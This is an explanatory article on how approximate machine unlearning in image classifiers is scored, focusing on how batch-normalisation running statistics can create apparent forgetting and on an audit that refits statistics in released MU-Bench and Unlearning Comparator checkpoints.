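# Measurement errors in evaluating approximate machine unlearning

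## What is approximate unlearning, and how is it usually scored?

Machine unlearning is the removal of chosen training data's influence from a machine-learning model after training. It may be needed when someone withdraws permission to use their photographs, or when a hospital finds that some of its scans carried the wrong diagnosis. Removing what a neural network learned from files is much harder than deleting the files, because training spreads each example's effect over millions of weights and nobody can reliably trace it back. The legal pressure comes mainly from privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people ask for the deletion of their data. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, credit Cao and Yang with coining the term in 2015.

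A developer can always remove the influence of deleted data by discarding the model and training a new one from scratch on the remaining data. Researchers call this exact unlearning, because the new weights never depended on the deleted data. SISA, another exact method, needs less compute. The developer trains separate models on separate shards of the data and combines their predictions, so a deletion affects only one shard's model. But SISA has to be in place before training starts, and full retraining takes about as much compute as the original run.

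Approximate unlearning edits the weights of a trained model, usually with a short period of further training, so that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on the deleted data. This can take much less computation than retraining from scratch. Some methods have guarantees, but only under assumptions, such as a convex loss function, that deep networks violate. Most have no proof, so the only evidence that the data's influence is gone comes from measurements on the edited model.

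### The data sets, the reference and the two parts of a classifier

*Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) sets out vocabulary that most papers share. The training set is split into the forget set, which the developer wants to remove, and the retain set, which is everything else. A test set from the same source is never used in training. The original model is trained on the whole training set, and an unlearning method turns it into the unlearned model. The retrained reference is trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Exact unlearning would produce such a model, so it is the usual standard, although two retrained references will differ somewhat because training involves random choices.

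In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) write an image classifier as f(x) = Wφ(x) + b. The encoder φ turns an image x into a feature vector, a list of numbers that summarises the image. The head is a linear layer, with matrix W and vector b, that turns the feature vector into one score per class. The model labels the image with the highest-scoring class. Accuracy depends on both the encoder and the head, so it can't show which one caused the errors. If an unlearned model stops labelling cats correctly, its encoder may no longer separate cats from dogs, or its head may never give "cat" the top score.

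### Removing a class or removing scattered examples

In class unlearning, the forget set contains every training example of one or more classes, such as all the cats. In example unlearning, it contains scattered examples, often a random sample across all classes. The two tasks look similar in code, but their correct results are very different.

After the removal of a whole class, the retrained reference has no examples from which to learn that label, so it labels 0% of the class's members correctly. Gao and colleagues found this in all six of their class-removal settings, on the image data sets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Their original CIFAR-10 model had correctly labelled about 94% of the test images from the class.

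Scattered examples are different. The reference did not train on those particular cats, but it trained on thousands of other cats, and it labels the missing ones about as well as it labels test images. Its accuracy on the forget set is therefore close to its test accuracy. (This holds for a random sample. If the developer removes oddities or mislabelled images, the reference will do worse on them than on the test set.)

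The table below uses invented numbers for a classifier with 92% test accuracy. Every entry is forget accuracy, meaning accuracy on the forget set.

| Data to remove | Original model | Retrained reference | Unlearned model P | Unlearned model Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One whole class | 99% | 0% | 0%, matches the reference | 92%, has forgotten little |
| 500 scattered examples | 99% | 92% | 0%, far below the reference | 92%, matches the reference |

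A forget accuracy of 0% is the correct result in the upper row but suggests a problem in the lower row. If a model gets all 500 ordinary images wrong while labeling similar images correctly, it has learned to treat those 500 differently from images it never saw. An outsider who notices the unusual errors can work out which images the developer deleted.

Developers also remove part of a class. Kurmanji and colleagues found that, for every method they tested, this selective unlearning was harder than removing a full class.

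### The main methods

Researchers have proposed dozens of approximate methods, and Cadet and colleagues compared 18 of them. The methods below recur in studies of how to measure unlearning.

- Retain-only fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the retain set and leaves the forget set out. It is weak for class removal: Gao and colleagues still measured 47.67% accuracy on test images of a removed CIFAR-10 class.
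- Gradient ascent takes training steps in the reverse direction, so that the loss on the forget set rises. NegGrad is the usual name for this idea, sometimes with an added loss that protects the retain set; NegGrad+ always pairs the ascent with ordinary descent on retained data.
- Random relabelling trains the model on the forget set with randomly chosen labels, often together with correctly labelled retained data.
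- SalUn (saliency unlearning) also uses random labels, but first identifies the weights most relevant to the forget set and concentrates the changes there.
- SCRUB copies the original model into a "student" and keeps the original as a frozen "teacher". Training pushes the student's outputs away from the teacher's on the forget set and holds them close on the retain set, in alternating passes, with extra passes over retained data at the end to repair damage.
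- Bad teaching gives the student two teachers. It imitates the original model on retained data and a randomly initialised network on the forget set.
- SSD (selective synaptic dampening) involves no further training. It estimates how much each weight matters to the forget set and to the training data as a whole, then shrinks the weights that matter disproportionately to the forget set.
- UNSIR generates noise that maximises the model's error on the class to be forgotten, trains on this noise to impair the relevant weights, and then repairs the model with retained data.
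- Amnesiac unlearning needs a log of the original training run. The developer records which examples went into each batch and how the batch changed the weights, and later subtracts the changes from batches that held forget data. Kurmanji and colleagues note the heavy storage cost, and that the result can be a poor stand-in for a model that never had those updates.

### The usual scores

Nearly every evaluation reports forget accuracy, retain accuracy (on the kept training data) and test accuracy. When a whole class is removed, the test set also has to be split into data to forget and data to keep. *Unlearning Comparator* (2025), which presents a visual tool for comparing methods, therefore lists forget and retain accuracies separately for training and test examples. Papers use "forget accuracy" for both the training and the test version, so readers have to check which one is meant.

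The tool's documentation marks both forget accuracies as "lower is better". That suits class removal, but for scattered examples it favors the wrong model, model P in the lower row of the table above.

Comparing the unlearned model with the retrained reference avoids this problem. Cadet and colleagues divide the unlearned model's accuracy on each data set by the reference's. If the reference labels 92% of the forget set correctly and the unlearned model 96%, the ratio is 1.04, which deviates from the ideal value of 1 by 0.04. They add up the deviations for the forget, retain and test sets, so a total of 0 is a perfect match. The score suits their forget sets, which were uniform random samples of 10% of the training data. It doesn't work when a whole class is removed, because the reference's accuracy on the forget set is then zero and the ratio is undefined.

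The other common score comes from a membership-inference attack, which uses a model's outputs to predict whether an example was in its training data. In the simple version that Cadet and colleagues ran first, the evaluator computes the unlearned model's loss on forget-set examples and on an equal number of validation examples, which no model trained on. The evaluator then fits a logistic regression to distinguish the two groups by their losses alone. An accuracy near 50% is no better than guessing, which is the desired result when the forget set is a random sample. An accuracy near 100% means that the model's losses on the forget set are still clearly different from its losses on the validation examples.

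Published scores can also contain simpler errors. *MU-Bench* (Cheng and Amiri, 2024), a benchmark covering images, text, speech and video, lists attack success rates of 8.6% to 14.7% for five methods. It also lists the same five figures, method for method, as average running times in hours. At least one of the two tables presumably contains a copying mistake.

### A real pass rule

Most papers report the scores and leave the verdict to the reader. MU-Bench is an exception: according to Shen and Li (2026), in *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint*, the benchmark accepts an unlearned model when

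|forget accuracy − test accuracy| ≤ 0.05,

with forget accuracy measured on the forget set and both accuracies written as fractions. The permitted gap is thus five percentage points (pp). In one of their examples, a model that had 2% of its training data removed by bad teaching shows a gap of 0.0414, and passes with less than one point to spare.

The rule uses no retrained reference. It assumes, like the lower row of the table, that a model that has lost the influence of some random examples should handle them like test data. Cheng and Amiri delete random samples of 1% to 10% of each training set, so the assumption fits their benchmark. It fails for class removal, where a perfect retrained reference with 0% forget accuracy and 92% test accuracy would miss the limit by 87 points.

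Even in the setting it was designed for, the rule can pass models that should fail. A model that overfits very little, with say 95% accuracy on its training data and 92% on test data, would pass before any unlearning took place. Because the rule limits only the difference between the two accuracies and not their level, it would also pass a ruined model that guesses at random among a hundred classes and scores about 1% on both sets.

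Shen and Li examined 180 released MU-Bench checkpoints (saved copies of a model) for CIFAR-100, of which 72 pass, 73 fail, and 35 have no usable results. None of the 45 SalUn checkpoints passes. This is consistent with Cheng and Amiri's remark that SalUn preserves test accuracy on CIFAR-100 but fails to forget the deleted images, although Shen and Li could not reproduce the forget accuracies published for SalUn. NegGrad accounts for 45 of the 71 passing checkpoints whose published accuracies Shen and Li reproduced. This is more surprising, because Cheng and Amiri judge NegGrad ineffective overall, as it severely damages accuracy on test and retained data. Their judgement is based on averages over many tasks, so it does not prove that these 45 models are poor. But a method that lowers every accuracy could pass this rule easily, so anyone who uses the rule should also check test accuracy.

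Cheng and Amiri chose scores that don't use a retrained model as a reference, because retraining is expensive and the data are sometimes no longer available. A developer who wants to remove an abstract concept may also have no list of examples to leave out. Cheng and Amiri further object that a retrained model often keeps an undesirably high accuracy on the deleted data. By the logic of the table, however, a model should have high accuracy on scattered examples of a familiar class, so this is a defect only if the developer wanted something other than the removal of those examples' influence.

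### Two goals under one name

Suppose a developer deletes 200 photographs of a rare bird from a model's training data. The photographer may have asked for this so that the pictures have no effect on the model. Or the developer may want the model to be unable to recognise the bird, because poachers are using the model. If other pictures of the bird remain in the retain set, a model retrained on that set would fully meet the photographer's request but could still recognise the bird almost as well as before.

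Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that the field has treated two problems as one and has therefore picked unsuitable metrics and baselines. They call removing the influence of given examples "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for the wider task of also removing the influence of the whole subdistribution from which the examples came. *Position* (2026), a paper about the overuse of the term in research on language models, draws a similar line but reserves "machine unlearning" for the narrower task of deleting a specified data set, judged against retraining. It argues that other kinds of forgetting need their own names and guarantees. Since the two proposals define "unlearning" in conflicting ways, it is safer to call the goals influence removal and concept removal.

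The retrained reference is the target by definition for influence removal, but it may fall short for concept removal because a model can still derive an unwanted fact or ability from data that nobody thought to delete. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) makes this point about generative models, whose outputs can combine patterns from many examples. The paper also distinguishes removal from suppression, in which the developer acts on the model's outputs. A filter that blocks every mention of the bird may be a sensible safeguard, but the 200 photographs may still affect the weights.

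The best error on the forget set depends on the goal of unlearning. When the aim is to remove a bias, Kurmanji and colleagues want the highest possible error, because the model should never repeat the biased labels. For privacy, they want an error only as high as that of the retrained reference, since a higher one can expose which examples were deleted. SCRUB tends to overshoot the privacy target, so they added a rewinding step. The developer saves the model after every pass and builds a validation set with the same mix of classes as the forget set. The final model's error on this validation set is an estimate of the error expected on such examples from a model that hasn't trained on them. The developer then goes back to the saved version whose error on the forget set is closest to that estimate.

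### Measurement failure and encoder failure

A disappointing or suspiciously good score can result from a measurement failure or an encoder failure. A measurement failure occurs when the score inaccurately reflects what the model does or what information it holds. The cause may be the probe (a small classifier trained on the encoder's features), the attack, the reference, or the stored normalisation values that some networks use alongside their weights. An encoder failure occurs when the model's encoder keeps more information about the forget data than the goal allows.

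Under influence removal, an unlearned model's encoder may retain as much information about the forgotten data as the retrained reference's encoder holds. The encoder fails if it retains more than that, and the measurement fails if a score shows an excess that doesn't exist or hides one that does. The amount allowed can be substantial. For example, an encoder trained on dogs, foxes and horses learns about fur and ears, so its features may group cats together even though the training data contained no cats.

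Under concept removal, the limit has to come from the purpose of the deletion. For example, it could require that nobody can recover a usable cat detector from the encoder with a few hours of work. An encoder can exceed this limit even if it matches the retrained reference exactly. The typical measurement failure here is apparent forgetting, where a score suggests successful forgetting but another legitimate way of testing the model does not. For example, the head alone can produce a forget accuracy of 0% on test images while the encoder still separates the class.

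Both failures can occur in the same model, because a misleadingly good score does not fix the encoder. For class removal, the expected accuracy on the forgotten class is 0% under both goals, which differ only in what the encoder may keep. Accuracy on that class therefore cannot show which goal a method has met.

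## How can a model's scores change when none of its weights do?

Many image classifiers store numbers that affect every prediction but that gradient steps don't set. These numbers belong to batch normalisation layers, which Ioffe and Szegedy introduced in 2015 to speed up training and which most standard convolutional networks use. Each of these layers stores a mean and a variance for every channel, where a channel is one of the parallel sets of features that the preceding layer computes. ResNet-18, a common network in unlearning experiments, has 4,800 of these channels, so it stores 9,600 means and variances in addition to roughly 11 million weights. If the stored values change, accuracy can fall sharply or recover while every weight stays the same.

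### How batch normalisation works

A batch-normalisation layer shifts and rescales each channel so that later layers receive inputs in a predictable range. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), a paper on pruned networks that detect attacks on internet-connected devices, gives the usual formula for turning an input x into an output y:

y = γ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

The layer subtracts a mean μ and divides by a standard deviation, the square root of the variance σ². The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The scale γ and the offset β are ordinary weights trained by gradient descent.

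The layer gets μ and σ² from different places depending on its mode. In training mode, it computes them from the current batch of images, so the output for one image depends on the other images in the batch. During the same pass it also updates the running statistics, which are the stored mean and variance. For the mean, the update is

μ ← (1 − m) μ + m μ_B

where μ_B is the mean of the current batch and m is the momentum, usually 0.1. The variance follows the same rule. Each new batch thus contributes a tenth of the new value, and the contribution of all earlier batches shrinks by a tenth.

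In evaluation mode, the layer normalises with the running statistics without updating them. A finished model normally runs in this mode, since its prediction for one photograph shouldn't depend on the others in its batch.

The update happens while images pass forward through the network, before any gradient step, so running images through a network in training mode changes the model even with a learning rate of zero. Excluding a layer's weights from training doesn't prevent the update. In the deep-learning library PyTorch, the usual way to stop it is to put the layer in evaluation mode.

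### One channel, worked through

Suppose that, in one channel, the retained data have mean 0 and variance 1, and the forget data have mean 2. The stored mean starts at 0 and the stored variance at 1. An unlearning method runs batches of only forget data through the network. With a momentum of 0.1, the stored mean after n batches is 2(1 − 0.9ⁿ). The table keeps the stored variance at 1 and sets γ = 1 and β = 0 to isolate the effect of the mean.

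| Forget-only batches | Stored mean | A retained input of 1 becomes | A forget input of 2 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1.18 |
| 7 | 1.04 | −0.04 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 1.76 | −0.76 | 0.24 |

In most convolutional networks, the next step is a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. After seven batches, the retained input of 1 has become slightly negative, so the ReLU passes zero to the later layers. If the retained values follow a normal distribution, half are positive at the start and only about 4% are after 20 batches.

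The same drift can look like successful unlearning. Suppose a very simple model labels an image "cat" whenever this channel's output exceeds 1. Cats are the forget class, and the values for cats and for other images both follow normal distributions with variance 1. At first the model correctly labels 84% of the cats and rejects 84% of the other images. After the 20 batches, it correctly labels 22% of the cats and rejects 99.7% of the other images. Forget accuracy has dropped and retain accuracy has risen, although the model's weights have not changed.

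The developer may not notice the drift in the training log. In training mode, the layer subtracts the current batch's mean, so its output for the forget data is always centred on 0. The logged loss is computed using this batch mean, but the finished model will use the stored mean.

### Overwritten and stale statistics

Unlearning can corrupt the running statistics in two ways. One is by overwriting them, as happened to the channel in the worked example. Unrepresentative batches passed through the layer in training mode, which moved the stored values towards those batches' statistics.

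Stored statistics become stale when the weights change and the statistics aren't updated to match. Suppose a developer keeps the layers in evaluation mode, so the stored mean remains 0, but unlearning changes the preceding layer's weights so that retained data now reach the channel with a mean of 1.5. Every retained value is then 1.5 too high after normalization, and many values that the ReLU used to block get through. This can happen even if no forget image was used to update the running statistics. Statistics that do update can also be stale, because they average over past batches. With a momentum of 0.1, about 12% of the stored value still comes from more than 20 batches ago, and if the weights change sharply in the last few steps, most of the stored mean still reflects the earlier weights.

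Overwriting is mainly a danger in class unlearning. A batch of only cat images has unusual statistics, but a batch of randomly chosen training images has roughly the same mean and variance as the retained data, so it barely changes the stored values. Staleness can affect both class unlearning and the unlearning of randomly chosen images.

Either fault can lower forget accuracy, retain accuracy or both, depending on which channels have drifted and which classes rely on them. The unlearning method may then appear to damage the model if both scores drop, or to work if only forget accuracy drops.

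No single setting prevents both faults. Evaluation mode keeps the stored statistics from being overwritten, but they go stale as the weights change, which can lower accuracy. In one experiment, Shen and Li fine-tuned models on retained data alone, once normally and once with only the update of the stored statistics switched off. Both runs ended with identical weights, but test accuracy was 9.5 points lower without the update. Training mode updates the statistics as the weights change, but whatever the batches contain also affects them. A retrained reference usually has neither problem, because it collects its statistics from retained data only and its training typically ends with small steps that hardly change the weights. An unlearned model and its reference may therefore differ in their stored statistics as well as in what their weights have learned.

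### A collapse during the development of PURGE

Jawandhia, Ahuja and colleagues (2026), in *PURGE*, describe a clear case of overwriting. PURGE is a method for class unlearning that tries to protect the retained data at every step. It computes a gradient g for the forgetting objective and a gradient g_r for the loss on retained data. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, it removes the conflicting part:

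g − (⟨g, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

For a small enough step, the result should not increase the loss on retained data, apart from second-order effects.

Early runs on CIFAR-10 nevertheless fell to 21.6% test accuracy within a few hundred iterations, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten classes. Each forget batch held images from only one class, and Jawandhia and colleagues found that these batches were overwriting the running statistics in the batch-normalisation layers. The collapse stopped when they switched all these layers to evaluation mode, and they kept this setting for all later experiments. They warn that any method that uses single-class batches may have the same problem.

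The projection couldn't have prevented the collapse, because it restricts only the gradient step, and the running statistics change outside that step. Adding retained batches would have helped only partly. PURGE's published algorithm pairs each forget batch with a retained one. If both passed through the channel in the worked example in training mode, its stored mean would eventually alternate between about 0.95 and 1.05, far from the correct value of 0.

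This was a debugging observation, and the two versions of the method ended with different weights, because using evaluation mode during unlearning changes the outputs, which changes the gradients and therefore the weights. The repair shows that training mode caused the collapse, but not how much of the lost accuracy came from the final stored statistics and how much from weights trained under distorted conditions. Separating the two would require changing only the statistics.

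### Normalising a class with its own statistics

In *Testing the "Benign Running Statistics" Hypothesis*, Saffarini changed the running statistics of 22 ordinary trained classifiers that had undergone no unlearning. The models covered four convolutional architectures and three data sets. Each model classified images with its normal statistics, with statistics from the image's own class, and with statistics from a different class.

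Surprisingly, a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 classified images far less accurately with their own class's statistics, such as cat statistics for cats, than with another class's. Accuracy was 3.5% with the image's own class's statistics, which is well below chance, and 65.4% with another class's.

This happens because, in the formula, subtracting the cats' own mean puts the average cat at exactly β in every channel, whatever made cats distinctive beforehand. In the worked example's channel, cats stand out because their mean is 2 and the mean of other images is 0. Subtracting 2 from the cats removes the difference that later layers use to recognise them. Dog statistics are also wrong for cats, but they usually leave some of that difference in place.

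If forget-only batches in a class-unlearning experiment have filled the running statistics with cat values, the model normalises cats with their own class's statistics and every other image with those of a different class. Going by Saffarini's figures, such a model would label about 3.5% of cats and 65.4% of other images correctly. An evaluator could mistake this for the result of a crude but effective unlearning method, even if none of the model's weights had changed.

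On a CIFAR-10 test set with equally sized classes, those two figures average about 59%, far above the 21.6% in PURGE's early runs. Jawandhia and colleagues used a different network, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that PURGE's early runs had damaged the weights too.

Saffarini also replaced the mean and the variance separately. Accuracy was 76.7% with only the class's mean, 27.2% with only its variance, and 2.8% with both. The channel in the worked example holds the variance fixed, so it leaves out the change that did more harm in this experiment. If the channel's stored variance fell to 0.25 as the mean rose to 1.76, the retained input of 1 would come out at −1.51 instead of −0.76.

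The damage also grew from layer to layer. When Saffarini replaced the statistics in one layer at a time, the accuracy losses added up to 29.4 points, but replacing them in all layers at once lowered accuracy by 86.8 points. Each layer passes distorted values to the next, which then applies unsuitable statistics to them.

Saffarini then tested whether the encoder had lost the classes. A linear probe, trained on the features computed with the substituted statistics, reached at least 99.7% accuracy. Saffarini concludes that the encoder was intact. That is plausible, but the probe's accuracy may be inflated. The drop of 86.8 points implies that the undisturbed network was only about 90% accurate, so the probe was more accurate with the disturbed features than the network was with its normal ones. This is likely because each image was normalised with its own class's statistics, so the features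 depend partly on the correct label. A probe can then classify the images by detecting which of the ten sets of statistics was used, without using any information about the animals in them.

In another test, Saffarini divided all class scores by a positive constant. This made the model's confidence more realistic but left its accuracy unchanged, because such a division never changes which score is highest. The test therefore could not have explained the lost accuracy.

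The same effect can distort scores when an evaluator forgets to switch a model to evaluation mode. Evaluators often measure forget accuracy for a class on batches that contain only that class. In training mode, the batch normalisation layers would normalise each batch with its own statistics, so even an untouched model could appear to have forgotten the class. The evaluation would also update the stored statistics with each batch, which would distort later measurements.

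### Refitting the statistics

A refit recomputes the running statistics from retained data without changing any trainable weight. The evaluator passes retained images through the network, measures the mean and variance in each channel, and replaces the stored values with the results. This requires no labels or gradients. In the worked example, a refit returns the channel's stored mean from 1.76 to 0. The retained input of 1 again produces an output of 1, and the simple cat detector again recognises 84% of cats.

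Researchers used this operation long before anyone applied it to unlearning, usually after changing weights in ways that made the old statistics unsuitable. *Input-Layer Starvation* uses it after pruning, with 200 batches of 4,096 training records. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026), which trains one model to generate the weights of others, uses it on newly generated ResNets and finds that it makes them significantly more accurate. Those ResNets were never trained themselves, so their statistics can't have been right beforehand.

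In *The BatchNorm Illusion*, Kalani, Mandal and colleagues (2026) used the refit to test unlearning. Shen and Li report that the team trained models with nine unlearning methods and then refitted the statistics, which reversed forget accuracy by up to 78 points. The team also proved that any gap opened by the refit comes from the running statistics, because the weights don't change. The effect vanished in a control without normalisation layers. Such a network has no running statistics to replace, so the control mainly confirms that the rest of the test procedure doesn't create a gap.

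Suppose a model has had a class removed and labels 2% of that class's test images correctly as released, but 80% after a refit of its stored statistics. The refit used no labels and changed no weights. It only supplied two numbers per channel, computed from images of other classes, and these can't have taught the model what the removed class looks like or which label belongs to it. The unchanged weights could therefore already classify the forget data. The forgetting lay in the stored statistics, which makes this a case of apparent forgetting.

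For class removal, that finding also means the weights still hold something learned from the class, because the model reaches 80% forget accuracy after a refit, while a retrained reference would stay at or near 0%.

When the forget set consists of scattered examples, most of which a retrained reference also labels correctly, the same rise in forget accuracy can be harmless. Suppose a refit raises an unlearned model's accuracy from 60% to 92% on both the forget set and the test set. The refit has then repaired a model that was failing on all kinds of images. The model's weights can classify the forget data, but so can the reference's, so this accuracy doesn't show whether those examples still influence the model.

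If forget accuracy stays at zero after a refit, that doesn't show that the encoder has forgotten, because the head alone can keep the accuracy at zero.

The stored statistics are part of the released model, so one could argue that an unlearning method deserves credit for whatever the complete model does. Shen and Li accept much of this, and treat the refit as a second defensible reading rather than a correction. The objection is strongest for a model that people can reach only through a website, where the company controls the statistics. It is weak if the company releases the files, because anyone who downloads them can refit the statistics with a modest collection of unlabelled images, which makes a removed ability very easy to recover.

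The 78-point figure is a maximum, and it comes from models that the researchers trained themselves. Shen and Li's audit of released checkpoints found reversals about that large only among models that had failed their own benchmark's criterion. PURGE and *The BatchNorm Illusion* are also not fully independent evidence, because Yash Sinha co-wrote both papers.

In other settings the statistics hardly matter. *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (2026) examines image retrieval on Market-1501, a collection of pedestrian photographs in which the task is to find other pictures of the same person. It compares removing all images of chosen people with updating statistics and with frozen ones. Freezing changed the result of a membership-inference attack by only 0.006. Retrieval quality fell by 1.9 points in one configuration of the model and rose by 0.8 in another. The paper concludes that the running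 statistics didn't leak information about membership in this case. This does not contradict the large reversals, because a membership attack measures something different from forget accuracy, but it shows that batch normalisation doesn't always cause a serious problem.

### Why other normalisation layers lack this route

Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) uses a similar formula, but computes the mean and variance across the features of a single input. Suppose an input has the feature values 3, 1, −1 and −3. Their mean is 0 and their variance is 5, so the layer normalises them to about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, then applies its learned scale and offset. The calculation is the same in training and evaluation, and doesn't depend on earlier inputs or the rest of the batch.

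Group normalisation (GroupNorm) divides the channels of one image into groups and computes a mean and variance within each group. RMSNorm, which is common in language models, divides the features by their root mean square without subtracting the mean. These layers keep no running averages that forget batches could overwrite, or that could become outdated or need refitting. Saffarini used GroupNorm networks as a control, and the substitution did not affect them.

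Batch normalisation could also work without stored statistics, but the model's predictions would then always depend on the other images in the batch. The alternatives avoid this dependence by never combining information from different inputs.

The effect is therefore confined to models with batch normalisation, chiefly convolutional image classifiers. As Shen and Li point out, the language models that most current unlearning research deals with use LayerNorm or RMSNorm. Unlearning can still change what those layers do, because their scales and offsets are weights that gradient steps can alter. But if a language model with these layers has different forget accuracy in two tests on the same examples, the evaluator has to look for another cause, such as changed weights, different prompts or lower numerical precision.

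## How far do published unlearning results depend on batch-normalisation statistics?

Some researchers release their unlearned models with their results, so anyone can refit the running statistics and check whether the published numbers hold. Shen and Li did this for 263 checkpoints from two releases. Most accuracies barely changed. About a fifth of the 221 checkpoints they tested most thoroughly gained more forget accuracy than the usual variation between training runs would explain, but very few pass/fail verdicts clearly depended on the statistics.

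### The released models

Shen and Li needed releases that publish reproducible results for each checkpoint, and they found only two. One is Cheng and Amiri's MU-Bench, from which they used the ResNet-50 models for CIFAR-100 and the ResNet-50 and ResNet-34 models for CIFAR-10. The other accompanies *Unlearning Comparator* and contains 50 ResNet-18 models for CIFAR-10, one for each combination of five procedures and ten removed classes. One of the procedures is retraining from scratch, so this release has a retrained reference for every class, whereas MU-Bench has no retrained references.

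Before refitting a checkpoint, Shen and Li ran it as released and kept it only if they could reproduce its published accuracies to within two percentage points. Without this check, a change after the refit might have come from a mistake in loading the model or preparing the images. For example, the CIFAR-100 model from before unlearning labelled 83.28% of test images correctly, exactly as published, but two slightly different ways of preparing the images gave 82.17% and 81.31%.

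The 263 checkpoints that met this condition consist of 71 of the 72 CIFAR-100 models that pass MU-Bench's own rule, 150 of the 205 CIFAR-10 models from MU-Bench, and 42 of the 50 class-removal models. Of the 64 excluded checkpoints, 63 are SalUn models. For 54 of the 55 excluded SalUn models in the CIFAR-10 groups, only the forget accuracy failed to match, so the weights had evidently loaded correctly. Shen and Li conclude that the benchmark scored SalUn on a different set of images, which the release doesn't document. Their audit therefore provides very little evidence about SalUn, one of the best-known methods.

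### Ten refits and a sign test

For each refit, Shen and Li drew 8,000 retained images and applied the same random cropping and flipping as in the original training. They computed and stored the exact mean and variance for one batch-normalisation layer at a time, starting with the first, so each later layer received inputs that already reflected the new values. They compared file hashes from before and after the refit and confirmed that no trainable weight had changed. They did not use any of the 8,000 images to measure retain accuracy.

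A retrained reference, by contrast, accumulates its statistics while its weights are still changing. To check whether this matters, they refitted the statistics of the ten references in the class-removal release. The refitted values differed from the shipped ones by a median of 0.0019 of a channel's standard deviation, far below the 0.10 limit they had set in advance. For the unlearned models, the difference was 1.8 to 47.1 times as large, depending on the method.

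The result of a single refit depends on which images are sampled, so Shen and Li repeated the refit ten times for each of the 221 MU-Bench checkpoints, using new images and new random crops each time. They counted a checkpoint as displaced only if every refit raised its accuracy by more than 1.2 pp. This margin is the median spread in the benchmark's own results between models trained with different random seeds, so smaller differences can be expected from a change of seed alone.

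The rule that all ten refits must agree is a sign test. Suppose a checkpoint's true median shift is exactly 1.2 pp. Each refit is then as likely to land above the margin as below it, like a fair coin, and the probability that all ten land above it is

p = (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024 ≈ 0.00098.

The calculation doesn't assume that the shifts follow any particular distribution. Even if all 221 checkpoints were exactly at the margin, the expected number of false detections would be only about 0.2. Shen and Li also corrected for testing many checkpoints at once, using a method that allows for any correlation between them. Eight refits would not have been enough, because the probability of all eight agreeing by chance, 1/256, is too high to remain significant after that correction.

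The test is strict and can miss a checkpoint whose true shift is only slightly above the margin, so the count is a lower bound. The ten refits capture only the randomness of refitting one finished model, and don't show how another model trained by the same method would behave.

### What the refits changed

Forget accuracy, measured on the removed training images, was displaced in 47 of the 221 checkpoints. Retain accuracy was displaced in 39 and test accuracy in 40. Among the 47 checkpoints with displaced forget accuracy, the median rise in that accuracy was 2.247 pp. The count depends somewhat on the margin, with 56 at 1.0 pp and 31 at 1.5 pp. Using 4,000 or 16,000 images for the refit made little difference.

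Shen and Li give a breakdown by method for the first eight refits only, when the total was 48.

| Image data | Method | Checkpoints | Displaced on forget accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Bad teaching | 18 | 12 |
| CIFAR-100 | NegGrad | 45 | 8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Random relabelling | 8 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Bad teaching | 40 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | NegGrad | 55 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random relabelling | 55 | 6 |

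NegGrad on CIFAR-100 shows how an average can hide these shifts. Forget accuracy rose by 0.83 pp on average, with a 90% interval from 0.49 to 1.17. The whole interval lies within Shen and Li's margin of 1.2 pp either side of zero, so they call the average "equivalent to zero", meaning too small to matter. Yet 8 of the 45 checkpoints moved by more than 1.2 pp. The average describes the method fairly, but someone checking a single released model could have one of those eight.

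Twelve of the 18 CIFAR-100 checkpoints for bad teaching moved. The average change across all 18 was 2.47 pp, but its interval runs from −0.12 to 5.06 pp. The benchmark ran each method in three variants, and models from the same variant tend to resemble each other. Shen and Li therefore treat the 18 models as three groups, which are too few to estimate the average precisely. The result for a single model can be much more precise. One checkpoint gained 3.827 pp, and its refits varied by only 0.061 pp.

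These rises don't necessarily mean that the models still hold information about the removed images. For bad teaching, retain accuracy also rose by 2.23 pp and test accuracy by 1.86 pp, so the refit mostly restored accuracy on images in general. On average, forget accuracy rose only about 0.6 pp more than test accuracy. For NegGrad, forget and test accuracy rose by almost exactly the same amount.

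MU-Bench also publishes a score that compares a model's outputs on the forget set with those of a randomly initialised network. After refits, this score changed by more than it usually varies between seeds for 21 of 72 checkpoints. These included all 18 bad-teaching models, so the pattern doesn't depend on measuring accuracy.

For the class-removal release, accuracy on the nine retained classes is the most informative measure. The refit changed it by an average of 0.014 pp for the retrained references, 0.053 pp for CF-k (which fine-tunes the last few layers on retained data) and 1.916 pp for AdvNegGrad (a variant of NegGrad that also trains on retained data). For SSD, it rose by an average of 11.382 pp, mostly because of three badly damaged models.

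Accuracy on the removed class stayed at or near zero even where the refit improved the rest of the model. However, a finer comparison of outputs found that the refit moved SSD's models back towards the original in all ten classes, by an average of 1.67% of the distance between the original and the reference. The other methods showed no consistent movement.

### Surviving data or stale statistics?

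The shifts would be evidence of incomplete deletion if the shipped batch-normalisation statistics still reflected the removed images. The shifts could also occur because the statistics are stale, regardless of which images they came from. Shen and Li tested the first explanation directly on 20 CIFAR-100 checkpoints, the ten with the largest shifts and the ten with the smallest.

For each checkpoint, they refitted the statistics on three pools of 8,000 images. The baseline pool contained only retained images. In the second, removed images made up the same share as in the original training set, or 800 images for a model that had lost 10% of its data. The third included every removed image, or 5,000 of the 8,000 for the same model. The weights, image preparation and method of calculation stayed the same.

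Adding removed images in their original proportion raised forget accuracy by an average of 0.015 percentage points, and adding all of them raised it by 0.057 points. No checkpoint changed by as much as 0.5 points in either comparison, so the presence of removed images cannot explain shifts of two points or more.

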